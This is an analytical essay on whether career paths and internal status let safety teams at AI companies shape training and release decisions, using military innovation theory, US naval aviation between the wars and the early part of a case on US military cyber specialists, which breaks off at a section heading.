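# Do career paths and internal status decide whether safety teams shape AI lab decisions?

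## How a new specialist group gains influence, and how to tell whether it has

The companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, employ people to find, measure and reduce the risks of those models. These people make up a company's safety function. Some test models for dangerous abilities before release. Others work on alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend, or write the rules about what the company may train and sell. A safety function has influence when what its members say or do changes a decision on training, release, computing power or staffing. It can publish good research and have many staff without having influence in this sense.

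Scholars of the military have debated for about forty years a question similar to why some safety teams have influence and others don't. Armies and navies have repeatedly had to absorb new kinds of specialists, such as naval aviators, helicopter pilots and cyber officers, and only some of these groups came to shape how their service fought. One explanation is that a new group gains influence once it has a promotion path, a sequence of posts through which a specialist can reach the top ranks without leaving the specialty. The best-known version of this explanation comes from Stephen Rosen, a political scientist at Harvard.

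### Rosen's theory of peacetime innovation

Rosen set out the theory in a 1988 article, "New Ways of War", and then in a 1991 book, *Winning the Next War*. He wanted to explain why armed forces sometimes change in peacetime, with no defeat to force them, even though large organizations run on standard procedures and their leaders rose by mastering them. Fay (2016) points out in *Bureaucratic Rigidity, Miles' Law, and Military Innovation* that officers whose authority and prestige depend on the current way of fighting have little reason to support a change that would destroy it.

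Rosen kept the word "innovation" for large changes. *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999) quotes his 1988 definition: a major innovation forces one of a service's main combat arms, such as infantry or armor, to fight in a new way and to "abandon or downgrade traditional missions". Doing an accepted mission better is only reform. The distinction applies fairly well to AI companies. Teaching a model to refuse more dangerous requests is reform, because it improves a product the company was going to sell anyway. A safety team would be innovating in Rosen's sense if it changed which models the company trains, or when, because that would alter the company's main work. People usually doubt that safety teams can bring about this second kind of change.

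The process begins when respected senior officers see a lasting change in the strategic environment, which they can do without detailed knowledge of an enemy. American naval and Marine officers of the early twentieth century had poor intelligence about the Japanese navy, but they could see that the United States had taken on commitments across the Pacific and would need bases there. The officers then state what Rosen calls a new theory of victory, an account of how the service will win its next war. The Marines planned to seize defended islands, a mission that displaced their older work in small wars. After 1945, a group of Army generals proposed moving troops by helicopter, because massed ground troops had become too easy a target for nuclear weapons and heavy firepower. Both groups worked out their ideas in war games and map exercises well before they had the equipment or any proof from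 battle.

Such an idea has to become a set of tasks that juniors can practice and superiors can grade. The Marine Corps wrote manuals for amphibious landings, taught them in its schools and created a Fleet Marine Force to carry them out. Finally, the senior officers open a promotion path for the juniors who do the new tasks. Rosen puts great weight on this step because whoever controls promotion decides who will later command the service.

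The sponsors and the specialists are usually different people. Suzanne Nielsen explains in *An Army Transformed* (2010) that this is because only officers with traditional credentials have the credibility to create a new career path. By analogy, a safety team's most useful sponsor would be someone who earned their reputation by building models, and a distinguished outsider brought in to run the team might struggle.

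Rosen also studied two failures, carrier aviation in Britain's Royal Navy and counterinsurgency in the US Army. Both had outside support but no durable promotion path. President Kennedy made counterinsurgency a personal priority, yet Nielsen recounts that the Army made no meaningful change. Advising foreign troops did little for an officer's career. Gallo (2018), in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson's judgment that the Army gave the mission to its Special Forces and treated it as "peripheral (and trivial)". A safety team could similarly have a mandate from the top of its lab and no effect on what everyone else does.

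Rosen expects successful innovation to take about a generation because armed forces fill their senior posts by promoting officers who joined at the bottom. An officer who learns the new tasks as a lieutenant needs twenty years or more to reach a post with real influence over money and doctrine. Sponsors can protect these junior officers, who must still rise through the ranks. The dates of Rosen's three successes fit: amphibious warfare took from 1905 to 1940, carrier aviation from 1918 to 1943 and helicopter mobility from 1944 to 1965.

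The evidence for the theory is suggestive but rather thin. Isaacson and colleagues, working for the research institute RAND, tested it on the Israeli forces from 1948 to 1982, the North Vietnamese Army from 1965 to 1970, and the Chaco War of the 1930s between Bolivia and Paraguay. They found that senior champions and open career paths were useful signs of innovation. But all three were cases of successful innovation, so the study cannot show whether armies that failed to innovate also had champions and career paths. The researchers asked for more cases. Gallo objects that Rosen explains how militaries innovate but not why.

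Senior posts may also be a result of influence rather than its cause. Harvey Sapolsky, Benjamin Friedman and Brendan Green, whose work Fay quotes, observe that missiles launched from submarines gave submariners a chance, "if only fleeting", to lead the US Navy. In that case, the new weapon came before the high rank. Similarly, safety researchers at an AI company might win senior posts because its leaders already listen to them. The order of events therefore matters, because a promotion that comes after a change in decisions cannot have caused it.

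### Rival explanations

Barry Posen gave the classic opposing view in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which compares Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He argued that military organizations stagnate when left alone, because their members dislike uncertainty and have a vested interest in the existing distribution of power. In his account, they change after a serious failure or when civilian leaders step in. Civilians lack the expertise to write doctrine themselves, so they rely on "mavericks", professional officers who agree that change is necessary, as a writer in Small Wars Journal (2025) explains.

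Rosen replied to Posen that civilians can speed up an innovation already under way in a service but do not cause it. They do not control promotions, and officers can appear to obey an order to innovate while resisting it in practice. Billy Mitchell, the American officer who campaigned in public for air power, lacked legitimacy inside the service, and Rosen thought such mavericks often increase resistance to change.

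Posen and Rosen disagree even about the same event. Posen credited civilian intervention with Britain's air defense system, which helped win the Battle of Britain in 1940. Rosen found that the Royal Air Force had built the necessary organization for command and warning well before civilians intervened in 1937, which is why it could absorb radar so easily. Gallo, who studied the US Army and Marine Corps from 1945 to 2001, concluded that civilian intervention is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of doctrine. That weakens a strong form of Posen's thesis but is compatible with a weaker one, in which outsiders sometimes matter. Gallo was just as critical of single-cause explanations in general, and that criticism also applies to Rosen.

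Another school explains changes in military doctrine by rivalry between services. Cote (1996), in *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, compared two of the US Navy's submarine missile systems. The Navy built Polaris in fierce competition with the Air Force, as an alternative to land-based nuclear weapons, and American nuclear doctrine changed. It built Trident II in a period of cooperation, as a complement to the land-based forces, and doctrine did not change. Relations between the services explained this difference better than relations with civilians or bargaining inside the Navy. Two cases are limited evidence, but they show that a group's influence can depend on what its organization is competing for. AI companies mostly compete to release capable models quickly, which would tend to weaken a safety team. If important customers demanded evidence of safety, the same rivalry could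 strengthen it.

Others have turned to culture, meaning the shared understanding in an organization of what its work is and how to do it. Elizabeth Kier used it to explain why the British and French armies failed to renew their doctrine before the Second World War. Isaacson and colleagues left culture out of their framework because they thought it predicted little, but Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, reports that work on culture had largely come to dominate the study of military innovation, alongside a new interest in changes that begin with soldiers in the field. Such changes can be quick and effective without changing the larger organization. Griffin describes research by Sergio Catignani on the British army in Afghanistan which suggests that good improvisation at the lower levels may even reduce the pressure on the institution to learn. Similarly, a safety engineer on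 a product team might quietly fix each problem as it comes up, so that nobody more senior has to reconsider the plan.

Nielsen's own case suggests that formal authority also matters. In this account, the US Army recovered from Vietnam partly because a single body, its Training and Doctrine Command, had broad enough powers to coordinate changes in doctrine, training, equipment and personnel policy. A post without such powers may carry less influence than its title suggests. James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense, called even that job merely a "license to persuade".

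Applied to AI companies, these arguments give five explanations for why a safety team does or does not have influence. The first, from Rosen, is internal status, a group's standing inside its organization, which shows in rank, pay, prestige and who gets consulted. The second is stop authority, a formal right to delay or block a decision, whatever the holder's rank. The third is the commitment of top leaders. The fourth is closeness to the work, which companies seek through integration, the placing of safety staff inside research or product teams instead of in a separate unit. The fifth is outside pressure from legislators, regulators, courts, customers or the press, who play the role civilians have in Posen's argument.

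| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal status | Safety staff begin to win arguments after they gain rank and a promotion path | Senior, well-paid safety leaders keep losing on computing power or release dates |
| Stop authority | Decisions change where someone has the right to block them, even someone junior | The holder never dares to use the right, or executives override it |
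| Leaders' commitment | Influence follows the chief executive's views and changes when they do | Safety staff win against a reluctant chief executive |
| Closeness to the work | Staff inside a model team change more than a separate unit does | Integrated staff take on the team's deadlines and stop objecting |
| Outside pressure | Decisions change after a law, a lawsuit or a press report | Decisions change before anyone outside knows of the problem |

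These explanations overlap, and two are especially hard to separate. Rosen's process begins with committed senior people, so in its early years a rise in specialists' status looks the same as support from a senior sponsor. The difference should appear when the sponsor leaves or withdraws support, because specialists will then keep their influence only if a working promotion path has already put them into posts of their own.

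### Rank, budget and command in an AI lab

A safety team might influence four kinds of decisions at a company that trains frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The first kind concerns compute, the computing power that the company uses to train and study models. Compute is the scarcest item in a lab's budget. Training a large model can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and the same pool of chips has to serve paying customers and every research team, including safety researchers. The second kind concerns training, including how large a model to build, which abilities to aim for, when to start and whether to pause. The third kind concerns when to release a model, to whom and with what safeguards. The fourth kind concerns the safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards the company requires when a model has dangerous capabilities.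 OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Typically, safety staff test a new model and write up the results, and an internal committee or a designated officer gives advice. The chief executive or a small group of executives, overseen by a board of directors, then decides whether to release it. A safety team can therefore do a lot of work on a release without having any say in the decision.

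The closest equivalent to military rank is a place in the reporting line, the chain of managers a team answers to. It matters how many levels separate the head of safety from the chief executive, and whether the head of safety sits in the meeting where executives choose a release date. A safety team's budget covers headcount, salaries and compute, and compute is the part it can least do without. The military comparison may mislead here. A reviewer quoted by the publisher of Rosen's book concluded from it that innovation is "no harder during periods of budgetary austerity". Officers could indeed develop amphibious warfare with maps and war games, but much alignment research requires experiments on large models, which a team cannot run without chips.

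At an AI lab, the equivalent of a military command is responsibility for a major training run or product launch. Having led one is the credential that others in the company respect. If safety work never leads to such a job, ambitious researchers have to leave safety work to rise, and the company has no promotion path for safety specialists, however well it pays them.

### An open job market and a faster clock

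Rosen's theory comes from closed careers, such as a naval officer's, in which leaving the organization means leaving the profession. AI researchers have open careers, so a safety researcher can often join a competitor within weeks, and a company can fill a senior safety post from outside in a few months instead of slowly promoting someone junior. Open careers also create a source of power that the theory doesn't account for. Someone whose departure would hurt the company can bargain by threatening to leave, whatever their rank.

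The clock runs faster too. Labs bring out new models every few months and often redraw their organization charts within a year. A simple calculation, purely illustrative, shows what this does to a group that is trying to rise. Suppose that a fraction r of an organization's senior posts falls vacant each year, and that specialists, who hold none of the posts at the start, fill a share p of the vacancies. Each year they keep a fraction 1 − r of what they had and gain r × p. After t years their share of all senior posts is

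p(1 − (1 − r)^t)

Suppose specialists get three in ten of the openings (p = 0.3). In a slow organization, where a tenth of the senior posts turn over each year (r = 0.1), they hold about 12% of those posts after five years, 20% after ten and 25% after seventeen. The first specialists also need time to qualify for a senior post before any of this begins, so the whole process takes roughly the generation that Rosen describes. In a fast organization, where half of the posts turn over each year (r = 0.5), specialists hold 22.5% after two years.

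Fast turnover also undoes the gain quickly. If the fast organization then stops appointing specialists, their share drops from 22.5% to under 6% in two more years. In the slow organization, specialists who had reached 20% after a decade would still hold about 16% two years after appointments stopped. An AI company can thus give its safety researchers in two years a standing that a navy would take more than a decade to grant, and can remove it almost as quickly.

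The formula assumes that specialists leave at the same rate as everyone else. With p = 0.3, their share can never pass 30%, but if they leave twice as often as their colleagues, the limit falls to about 18%. A safety team whose senior members keep resigning may therefore stay weak in senior ranks even when the company hires replacements in good faith.

The last difference is that a safety team's success is hard to prove, because it consists of a harm not happening. Peacetime armed forces have a milder version of this problem. As Nielsen notes, they are preparing for a task they are not performing, so they cannot easily judge their present methods, let alone the alternatives. They rely on exercises, much as AI companies rely on tests of dangerous capabilities. But a war eventually came, and the carrier admirals could then point to sunken ships. A safety researcher who persuaded a company to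 hold back a model for three months may never learn whether the delay prevented anything, and colleagues who thought it a waste of time may never have to change their minds. Promotion normally rewards visible achievements, which puts safety work at a disadvantage.

### Organization charts, departures and changed decisions

An organization chart shows who reports to whom and who can formally sign off on a release, but not whether anyone listened to them. Military scholars distrust official documents for a similar reason. Rosen did not count a change in formal doctrine as innovation unless it changed the organization's essential workings. Gallo counts five changes in US Army doctrine between 1945 and 2001 and judges that two of them, which the Army promoted as major, changed principle rather than practice. A new safety framework or a grand new title calls for the same caution. Comparing charts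 from several years reveals more. If nobody in that time has risen from safety work to a post that controls compute or releases, there is probably no promotion path to such posts.

Resignations are vivid evidence but easy to misread, because people who resign are not a random sample of staff. Discontented people are more likely to leave, as are people with savings or another offer. Those who then speak publicly are an even less representative group, since some leavers have signed agreements not to criticize their employer and others want to keep their friends. The distortion can be large. If 20 of 100 safety staff feel ignored, and half of those 20 resign in a year along with 4 of the other 80, then 10 of the 14 leavers (71%) will describe a company that ignores its safety staff, although only 20% of the original staff felt that way. Statements from people who stay are biased in the opposite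 direction, because they depend on the company for their pay and may have stayed because someone listens to them. A resignation does show that one informed person found the situation bad enough to leave at a particular date, and a leaver may reveal details or documents that outsiders can check. Several resignations from the same level also help outsiders estimate turnover, which strongly affects the result in the example above.

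A changed decision is the evidence that comes closest to the definition of influence, and it is the hardest to get. It requires knowing what the company had planned, what the safety staff said, and that the plan changed because of what they said. Companies rarely publish the first two. A late release might reflect a safety objection, but it might just as well reflect a shortage of chips or an unfinished product, and executives have an incentive to give whichever reason sounds best. Posen and Rosen could not agree on who deserved the credit for British air defense decades after the event, so an account of a launch last spring, based on press reports and company statements, deserves a fair amount of doubt.

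A safety team can have influence without changing any decision. A research lead may never propose a risky training run because they expect the safety team to object. But a safety team that expects to lose may never raise its objection. Outsiders see no conflict in either case, and can distinguish the two only by finding out what people considered proposing and why they dropped it.

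## US naval aviation, 1921 to 1941: a bureau, a budget and reserved commands

Much of the evidence for the promotion argument comes from the US Navy between the world wars. In 1921 the Navy had a few hundred pilots and no aircraft carrier, and by 1941 it had an experienced carrier force. In the same years its pilots gained their own bureau, money for aircraft and commands that only officers trained in aviation could hold. Showing that these gains changed the fleet is harder than it looks.

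### Pilots without a route to command

Naval aviation came out of the First World War with a good record but poor prospects. It had grown from 48 pilots in April 1917 to more than 42,000 officers and men by the armistice. Yet in August 1919 the Navy reduced its Division of Naval Aviation to a section of the planning staff and gave many of its duties to other offices, according to *Bureau of Aeronautics*, a chapter in a history of the Navy Department's administration. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Roaring Twenties* notes that pilots were frustrated with their limited careers and lack of command. Command mattered because an officer usually needed a successful one to reach senior rank.

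The Navy's steam engineers had earlier faced a similar problem. In 1842 Congress put them in a separate staff corps, which made them ineligible to command ships. They got a bureau in 1862 but still had no military authority, even over their own men. Congress did not merge them with the line, the officers who can command ships, until 1899. *Toward an Air and Space Force* (Jelonek 1999), an Air Force officer's study of how the Navy absorbed aviation, estimates that the feud between engineers and line officers delayed the full acceptance of engineering by at least 40 years. The bureau seems to have done little for the engineers during the 37 years they had it without a route to command.

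William Moffett, who ran naval aviation from 1921 to 1933, remembered that feud. *The Paradoxical Paradigm* (Ivy, 1997) quotes him as saying he had "lived and bled" in the old divided Navy, and that he opposed a separate aviation corps for that reason. Pilots were to be line officers who served at sea and competed with everyone else for ships and promotion.

### The Bureau of Aeronautics and its money

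Congress created the Bureau of Aeronautics on July 12, 1921. Until then, the head of naval aviation had to consult the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, and then ask other bureaus to work on engines and aircraft. Moffett told a House subcommittee that the main drawback was lost time, since those bureaus had plenty of other work and might care more about their other work.

The new bureau took over the design, building, fitting out and repair of all Navy and Marine Corps aircraft. It also inherited a division of more than sixty people, over half of them aeronautical engineers and technicians, from the bureau that designed ships. A general order could require other bureaus that still did some of the aircraft work to do it "to the satisfaction of the Bureau of Aeronautics". In effect, this gave the new bureau limited authority to stop aircraft work, though not over ships or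 operations. Jelonek adds that bureau chiefs reported directly to the Secretary of the Navy, so Moffett had less to fear from a hostile Chief of Naval Operations.

Congress gave naval aviation $25,000 for the fiscal year 1912. The Statutes at Large for 1921 list $5,323,000 for new naval aircraft and equipment alone. Because the bureau controlled money on this scale, it could pay for engine starters, better engines and arresting gear, which stops a plane as it lands on a ship. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, argues that this let the bureau solve many small technical problems without defending each item in every year's budget.

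However, the bureau did not set its own total budget. Rear Admiral Joseph Strauss, who oversaw the budget, thought aviation was not very important and cut its funds. The bureau did not control careers either. Moffett could only make recommendations to the Bureau of Navigation, which assigned the Navy's officers to their posts. The admirals who ran it refused to treat aviators differently from other line officers. An AI safety team with its own compute but no say over promotions would be in a similar position.

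### Moffett as a sponsor

Moffett was the kind of sponsor Rosen describes. He had graduated from the Naval Academy in 1890, won the Medal of Honor in 1914 and commanded the battleship *Mississippi*. He had once scorned flying, and according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he told a young pilot, John Towers, that only crazy or foolish people did it. The gunnery exercises of 1920 helped change his mind. Aircraft watched where the *Mississippi*'s shells fell and reported back, and the ship's scores nearly equaled those of all the other battleships combined.

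He then presented aviation as a way to improve battleships. His assistant, Captain Henry Mustin, assured the General Board, a panel of senior admirals who advised on policy, that the whole aviation program was based on the battleship as the dominant factor in naval warfare. By mid-1925 a dozen battleships had catapults to launch planes. Mayer (2019), in *Incubate Innovation*, mentions a suspicion that Moffett disguised a bolder view of carriers so as "not to alarm the battleship admirals".

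Historians disagree about how much Moffett's standing mattered. Van Tol thinks that twelve years in the post gave him credibility with Congress and the General Board, and let him protect people with new ideas. Jelonek is more skeptical, arguing that the other bureaus still fought Moffett over staff and resources, and that several other officers could have done the job within a few years. Naval aviation kept growing after Moffett died in an airship crash in 1933, but this is only weak evidence that his standing mattered little, because the next chief, Ernest King, also strongly supported it.

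### The Act of 1926 and the officers who qualified late

In 1925 the Navy's airship *Shenandoah* crashed, and Billy Mitchell, the Army's loudest advocate of air power, accused the Navy of incompetence and negligence. President Coolidge appointed a board under Dwight Morrow, a banker, to examine American aviation. Its report of November 30, 1925 rejected a separate air force. It recommended that naval aviators have the same chances of promotion as other officers and that only aviators command carriers, seaplane support ships and aviation schools.

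Congress put most of this into law on June 24, 1926, in the *Act to authorize construction and procurement of aircraft and aircraft equipment* (1926). Its full title also includes the aim to "adjust and define status of operating personnel". According to the official chronology, *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995*, the Act reserved command of aviation stations, schools and flying units for naval aviators, created an Assistant Secretary of the Navy to promote aviation, and set up a five-year program to reach 1,000 useful planes. Carriers and tenders could be commanded by either aviators or naval aviation observers, who had learned the basics of flying but had not qualified as pilots. The command rule is still in the U.S. Code, where "naval flight officer" replaced "observer" in 1970.

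The allowance for observers mattered because hardly any career pilots were senior enough to command a carrier. A junior aviator in 1921 would not be eligible for captain for about twenty years. The law that created the bureau had already required its chief and at least 70% of its officers to be pilots or observers, so Moffett set up a course at Pensacola, Florida, where commanders and captains could qualify. He became the first observer in June 1922. Other senior officers trained as pilots in middle age to command carriers, including King in 1927 and William Halsey in 1934.

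Even so, qualified officers were scarce. *Early Years of a Decade of Service in the Naval Aeronautical Organization*, which follows the career of a Commander Turner, says that in late 1927 five admirals and a dozen captains and commanders senior to Turner were qualified as aviators or observers. Two non-aviators in a row had led the Asiatic Fleet's aircraft squadrons, the second until September 1927, because nobody qualified was available. Turner then took over at 42, fresh from flight training. The squadron's four pilots expected an improvement but would have preferred someone who had been in aviation as long as they had.

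Younger pilots also dismissed King and Halsey as "Johnnie-come-latelies". Officers who qualified late probably made the reserved posts useful sooner, because they had the seniority that career pilots lacked. But they were also the first to benefit from a rule meant to give aviators a career. Still, the rule gave ambitious battleship officers a reason to learn about aviation. An AI company could get a similar effect by requiring anyone who leads a major training run to have worked in safety. Its research leaders would then take more interest in safety work, though some might do only the minimum required.

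Career pilots had to wait much longer. In the late 1920s, Time's *Army & Navy* listed the captain of the carrier *Lexington* among only five new rear admirals, so commanding a carrier evidently did not prevent promotion. But Towers, who had learned to fly in the Navy's first years of aviation, did not become chief of the bureau until June 1939. In October 1942 the Navy promoted him to vice admiral and sent him to the Pacific, and Time complained that his key job in Washington had gone to a "battleship admiral" who had earned his pilot's rating late. After the five-star rank was created in December 1944, Time's *Clipped Wings* found no naval aviator on the Navy's next list of senior promotions. Pilots blamed King, by then the head of the Navy, who wore a pilot's wings himself. DeWitt Ramsey, a pilot since 1916, was finally about to become Vice Chief of Naval Operations when Time's *Airmen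 Going Up* appeared, around the end of 1945.

### The order of events in the fleet

If promotion drove the changes in the fleet, aviators should have gained rank before the main decisions went their way. The record is mixed:

| Period | Aviators' numbers and posts | Decisions about the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–1922 | 314 aviators in the regular Navy by June 1922 | Congress approves the first carrier in 1919 and two large ones in 1922; battleships start to carry planes |
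| 1925–1931 | Five admirals and at least a dozen captains and commanders qualified as aviators or observers by late 1927 | The first carrier's load rises from 12 planes to at least 42; carriers practice raids away from the battleships |
| 1938–1941 | 1,059 regular Navy pilots by June 1938; Towers heads the bureau from 1939 | Congress sets a minimum of 3,000 planes in 1938 and soon authorizes 15,000; carriers stay subordinate to the battle line |
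| 1942–1943 | Aviators get a Deputy Chief of Naval Operations for Air in 1943 | The Navy ends its battleship program |

A promotion path clearly played no part in the Navy getting its first carriers. In the summer of 1919, the General Board called aircraft "an essential arm of the fleet." Congress approved the conversion of a coal ship into the *Langley* that year, two years before the bureau existed. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the number of big-gun ships, but it let the Navy turn two unfinished battle cruisers that it would otherwise have had to scrap into the large carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Van Tol suggests that without such limits, spending on battleships might have crowded out carriers.

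The next changes began in war games at the Naval War College, where officers moved model fleets around under rules based on real data about ships and aircraft. Captain Joseph Reeves, who headed the college's tactics department, concluded from the games that a carrier's striking power depended on how many planes it could get into the air. Moffett put Reeves in command of the *Langley* to test the idea, and Reeves more than tripled the number of planes aboard, even though some aviators worried about safety.

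In a fleet exercise in 1929, Reeves, by then a rear admiral, took the *Saratoga* away from the main fleet and launched 83 planes in a mock attack on the Panama Canal. The defenders "sank" the ship several times afterward, but leading admirals praised the operation. Reeves had Moffett's protection and evidence that other admirals could check, and these seem to have mattered more than the pilots' rank. Military Strategy Magazine (2026) argues that, in naval power generally, new weapons bring no lasting advantage until an institution works them into its doctrine, training and operations.

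Closeness to the fleet's work probably helped too. Jelonek lists five policies that brought aviation into the Navy, and a career path is only one of them. The first, which he calls arguably the most important, was to familiarize other officers with aircraft by putting planes on their ships and in exercises. Pilots also learned the fleet's work. They normally served two years at sea before flight training and returned to sea after a flying tour. When King commanded the *Lexington*, he made pilots stand watch on the bridge.

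By 1940, according to Mayer, Navy leaders were aiming for a balanced fleet that favored neither battleships nor carriers. They chose carriers over battleships only during the war. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 put many of the battleships out of action, and the battleship program ended in the aftermath of the Battle of Midway in June 1942, according to Military Strategy Magazine. Two decades of new posts for aviators had given the Navy officers who knew how to fight with carriers, but had not led it to make that choice in peacetime.

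### Mitchell's campaign and the British alternative

Mitchell's approach was the opposite of Moffett's. He returned from Europe in early 1919 determined to win an independent air force on the British model. That summer he told senators that air power could make navies almost useless on the surface of the water, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Two bills to put all aviation under one department reached Congress in July 1919. The House bill never got out of committee, and the Senate sent its bill back to committee in early 1920, where it died.

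The campaign nevertheless changed the Navy. In the summer of 1919 the Secretary of the Navy, the existing bureau chiefs and even the director of naval aviation opposed a separate bureau of aeronautics. They changed their minds once they feared that Mitchell would take aviation away from them. Ivy gives Mitchell most of the credit for the bureau's creation. Mitchell's most famous stunt, the sinking of the captured German battleship *Ostfriesland* by Army bombers on July 21, 1921, could not have contributed because it came nine days after the bureau became law. According to Ivy, though, the sinking did convince Moffett to press for more carriers.

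Mitchell had less success in his own service. The Army took away his planning and training duties and later court-martialed him. In 1926 Army aviation became a semi-independent corps, which Ivy sees as a way to separate it from the rest of the Army. Mitchell may well have hardened resistance in the Army, as Rosen thought, but he also frightened the Navy into giving its aviators a bureau, which fits Cote's argument about rivalry between services.

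Moffett also used publicity, entering Navy pilots in air races and sending the *Langley* to northeastern ports for flying displays. Arthur Radford, a young officer who later became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, judged in 1924 that the bureau had "sold aviation to the public, but not to the Navy as a whole". Captains and gunnery officers wanted proof that aircraft made their ships fight better.

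Britain led the world in carrier aviation at the end of the First World War. But in 1918 it merged its naval and army flying services into the Royal Air Force, and most of the navy's experienced fliers went with them. According to Van Tol, the navy lost the officers who might have become senior advocates for carriers. An officer who wanted to fly now joined the air force, which promoted believers in strategic bombing and rarely put maritime fliers on the fast track.

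This supports the promotion argument, but the Royal Navy had other disadvantages too. It no longer controlled the purchase of its aircraft, and the air force consistently opposed larger air groups on carriers. It had no college where officers could test ideas as freely as the Americans did. It also could not afford to replace its early carriers, which limited what its planes could do. Careers probably mattered, but this comparison can't show how much they mattered on their own.

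### Outside pressure or promotion first?

Outside pressure came before each of the main reforms. Mitchell's campaign came before the bureau was created, and the crash of the *Shenandoah*, Mitchell's accusations and the Morrow Board came before the reserved commands. Rosen's claim that civilians do not control military promotions looks too strong here. Congress decided who could hold some of the posts that led to the rank of admiral, although it did not choose the admirals themselves. The Bureau of Navigation's attitude also suggests that the Navy would not have reserved those posts so soon on its own.

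But the outsiders mostly wrote down what insiders had already accepted. In 1921 the Chief of Naval Operations, Robert Coontz, predicted that aviators would one day command ships and fleets. In 1925 an internal board under his successor, Edward Eberle, asked for a definite policy on assigning aviators to aviation posts. The Morrow Board had wanted to reserve carriers for pilots, but the Act let observers command them too. Moffett had similarly told the Board that observers should command aviation units until younger pilots rose by the normal process.

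Some parts of the Act mattered more than others. The post of assistant secretary was vacant from June 1932 to September 1941, according to the list of office-holders in *United States Naval Aviation 1910–1995*, but aviation still grew. Money mattered more than the post. The Naval History and Heritage Command credits Depression public works programs with paying for more naval aircraft and ships, and that funding had little to do with anyone's rank in the Navy. The command rule cost almost nothing and stayed in force regardless of who was in office.

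After the reforms, aviators still had less say in high-level planning than they wanted. The Morrow Board had recommended places for them in the offices that planned operations and assigned officers, but they were not satisfied until one of the Navy's deputy chiefs took charge of aviation in 1943, seventeen years after commands were first reserved for them.

Outside pressure probably explains when the aviators got their bureau and their commands, while Moffett and other senior officers made the rules suit the Navy well enough to last. The promotion path took longer to have an effect. Its clearest result was a supply of officers ready to lead carriers in 1942. For a generation before that, most of the important decisions about the fleet had come from Congress, a treaty and admirals who had made their careers in battleships.

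## Cyber specialists in the US armed forces: attackers rose faster than maintainers

Naval aviators shared one basic skill, so a rule that reserved commands for people trained in aviation could help the whole group. But cyber specialists do two different jobs. Some break into foreign networks or hunt for intruders in American ones. Others maintain the military's own networks, keeping intruders out by installing software updates, managing passwords and setting up machines correctly. Between 1967 and 2018, cyber work went from a technical support task to a recognized form of warfare, with its own command and, in the Army, its own branch. The specialists who attack networks or hunt intruders gained far more from this change than those who maintain networks.

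### Two kinds of cyber work

Threat-focused work deals with an adversary and includes attacking foreign networks, detecting intrusions and responding to incidents (finding out what intruders did and removing them). Vulnerability-focused work deals with weaknesses in one's own systems and includes patching (installing fixes for known flaws), configuring machines and training users. The two overlap because a good maintainer has to know how attackers operate, but patching can prevent a break-in, while incident response starts after one.

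US military doctrine lists three cyber missions: offensive operations, defensive operations against threats that have already got in, and running and securing the Defense Department's own networks. It does not rank any of them above the others, but people who attack or respond to incidents have had more prestige and better chances of command than people who maintain networks.

Attackers rose faster than maintainers mainly because status in the armed forces comes from closeness to combat. Every service separates warfighting from support, and the most senior commanders lead fighting units. Attacking a network is easy to describe as fighting because the opponent reacts, whereas patching servers is much the same job that civilians do at banks. A successful attack also has a dramatic effect, at least in theory, while successful maintenance leaves the network working just as it did the day before.

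The Air Force's first unit for fighting in computer networks, the 609th Information Warfare Squadron, shows how early this ranking appeared. The Air Force ordered its creation in 1995 and put a fighter pilot in command. Members had to serve on defense before they could move to attack. In a 1998 exercise, the squadron's attackers overwhelmed its defenders and downloaded the plan for the air missions before commanders sent it out. A National Research Council committee that watched the exercise thought the squadron had its priorities backward, because defense was more important and more difficult. The committee pointed out that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, did the opposite by requiring its analysts to break codes before they could design them.

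### How break-ins persuaded commanders

At a conference in 1967, computer scientists first discussed in public how easily outsiders could penetrate shared computers. Over the next few years, testers from the intelligence world broke into every system they tried. For two decades, this work did little for anyone's military career. In November 1988, a self-spreading program disrupted much of the early internet, and the Defense Department and the services began to set up emergency response teams. These teams found intrusions that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Their rising counts became an argument for more money, but they were weaker evidence than they seemed because the number of computers on the internet was rising just as steeply.

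Kenneth Minihan, an Air Force general, had struggled for years to get colleagues to take computer security seriously. An exercise did more to persuade them than his earlier efforts had. After becoming director of the NSA in 1996, he got a computer attack included in the Joint Staff's annual exercise, Eligible Receiver. In June 1997 about 25 NSA staff broke into the computers of US Pacific Command and the National Military Command Center. The organizers had scheduled two weeks for the exercise but ended it after four days. The following February the Air Force discovered a real intrusion at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. Teenagers in California, with a helper in Israel, had exploited a known flaw.

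Eligible Receiver had shown that staff gave out passwords over the phone or threw them in the trash, and that administrators left well-known flaws unrepaired. Intrusion detection systems had worked, but reports of the intrusions arrived two weeks late. A sensible response would have covered maintenance as well as detection. Some communications staff proposed that the new joint task force for network defense also look for weaknesses in advance, but in October 1998 Jason Healey, an Air Force intelligence officer, recorded that the services had "strongly resisted" this.

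Of the task force's 19 planned posts, ten were for operations, five for intelligence and four for communications. Its first commander, John Campbell, was another fighter pilot. Campbell believed that the task force needed people whom commanders already respected, and that they could learn the technical side later. This is close to Rosen's view that new specialists need sponsors with traditional credentials. Choosing such people probably helped the task force win acceptance, but it also meant that people who knew how to run networks had little part in deciding what counted as defending them.

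In 1999, the Air Force investigated the previous year's most serious intrusions, in which the intruder had gained full control of a machine. It found that most had happened because someone had not followed security rules or acted on a warning, and it judged only 13% to be definitely unpreventable. Break-ins thus gave commanders good reason to value maintenance, but commanders mostly responded by raising the status of people who fight intruders.

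### Why maintenance stayed behind

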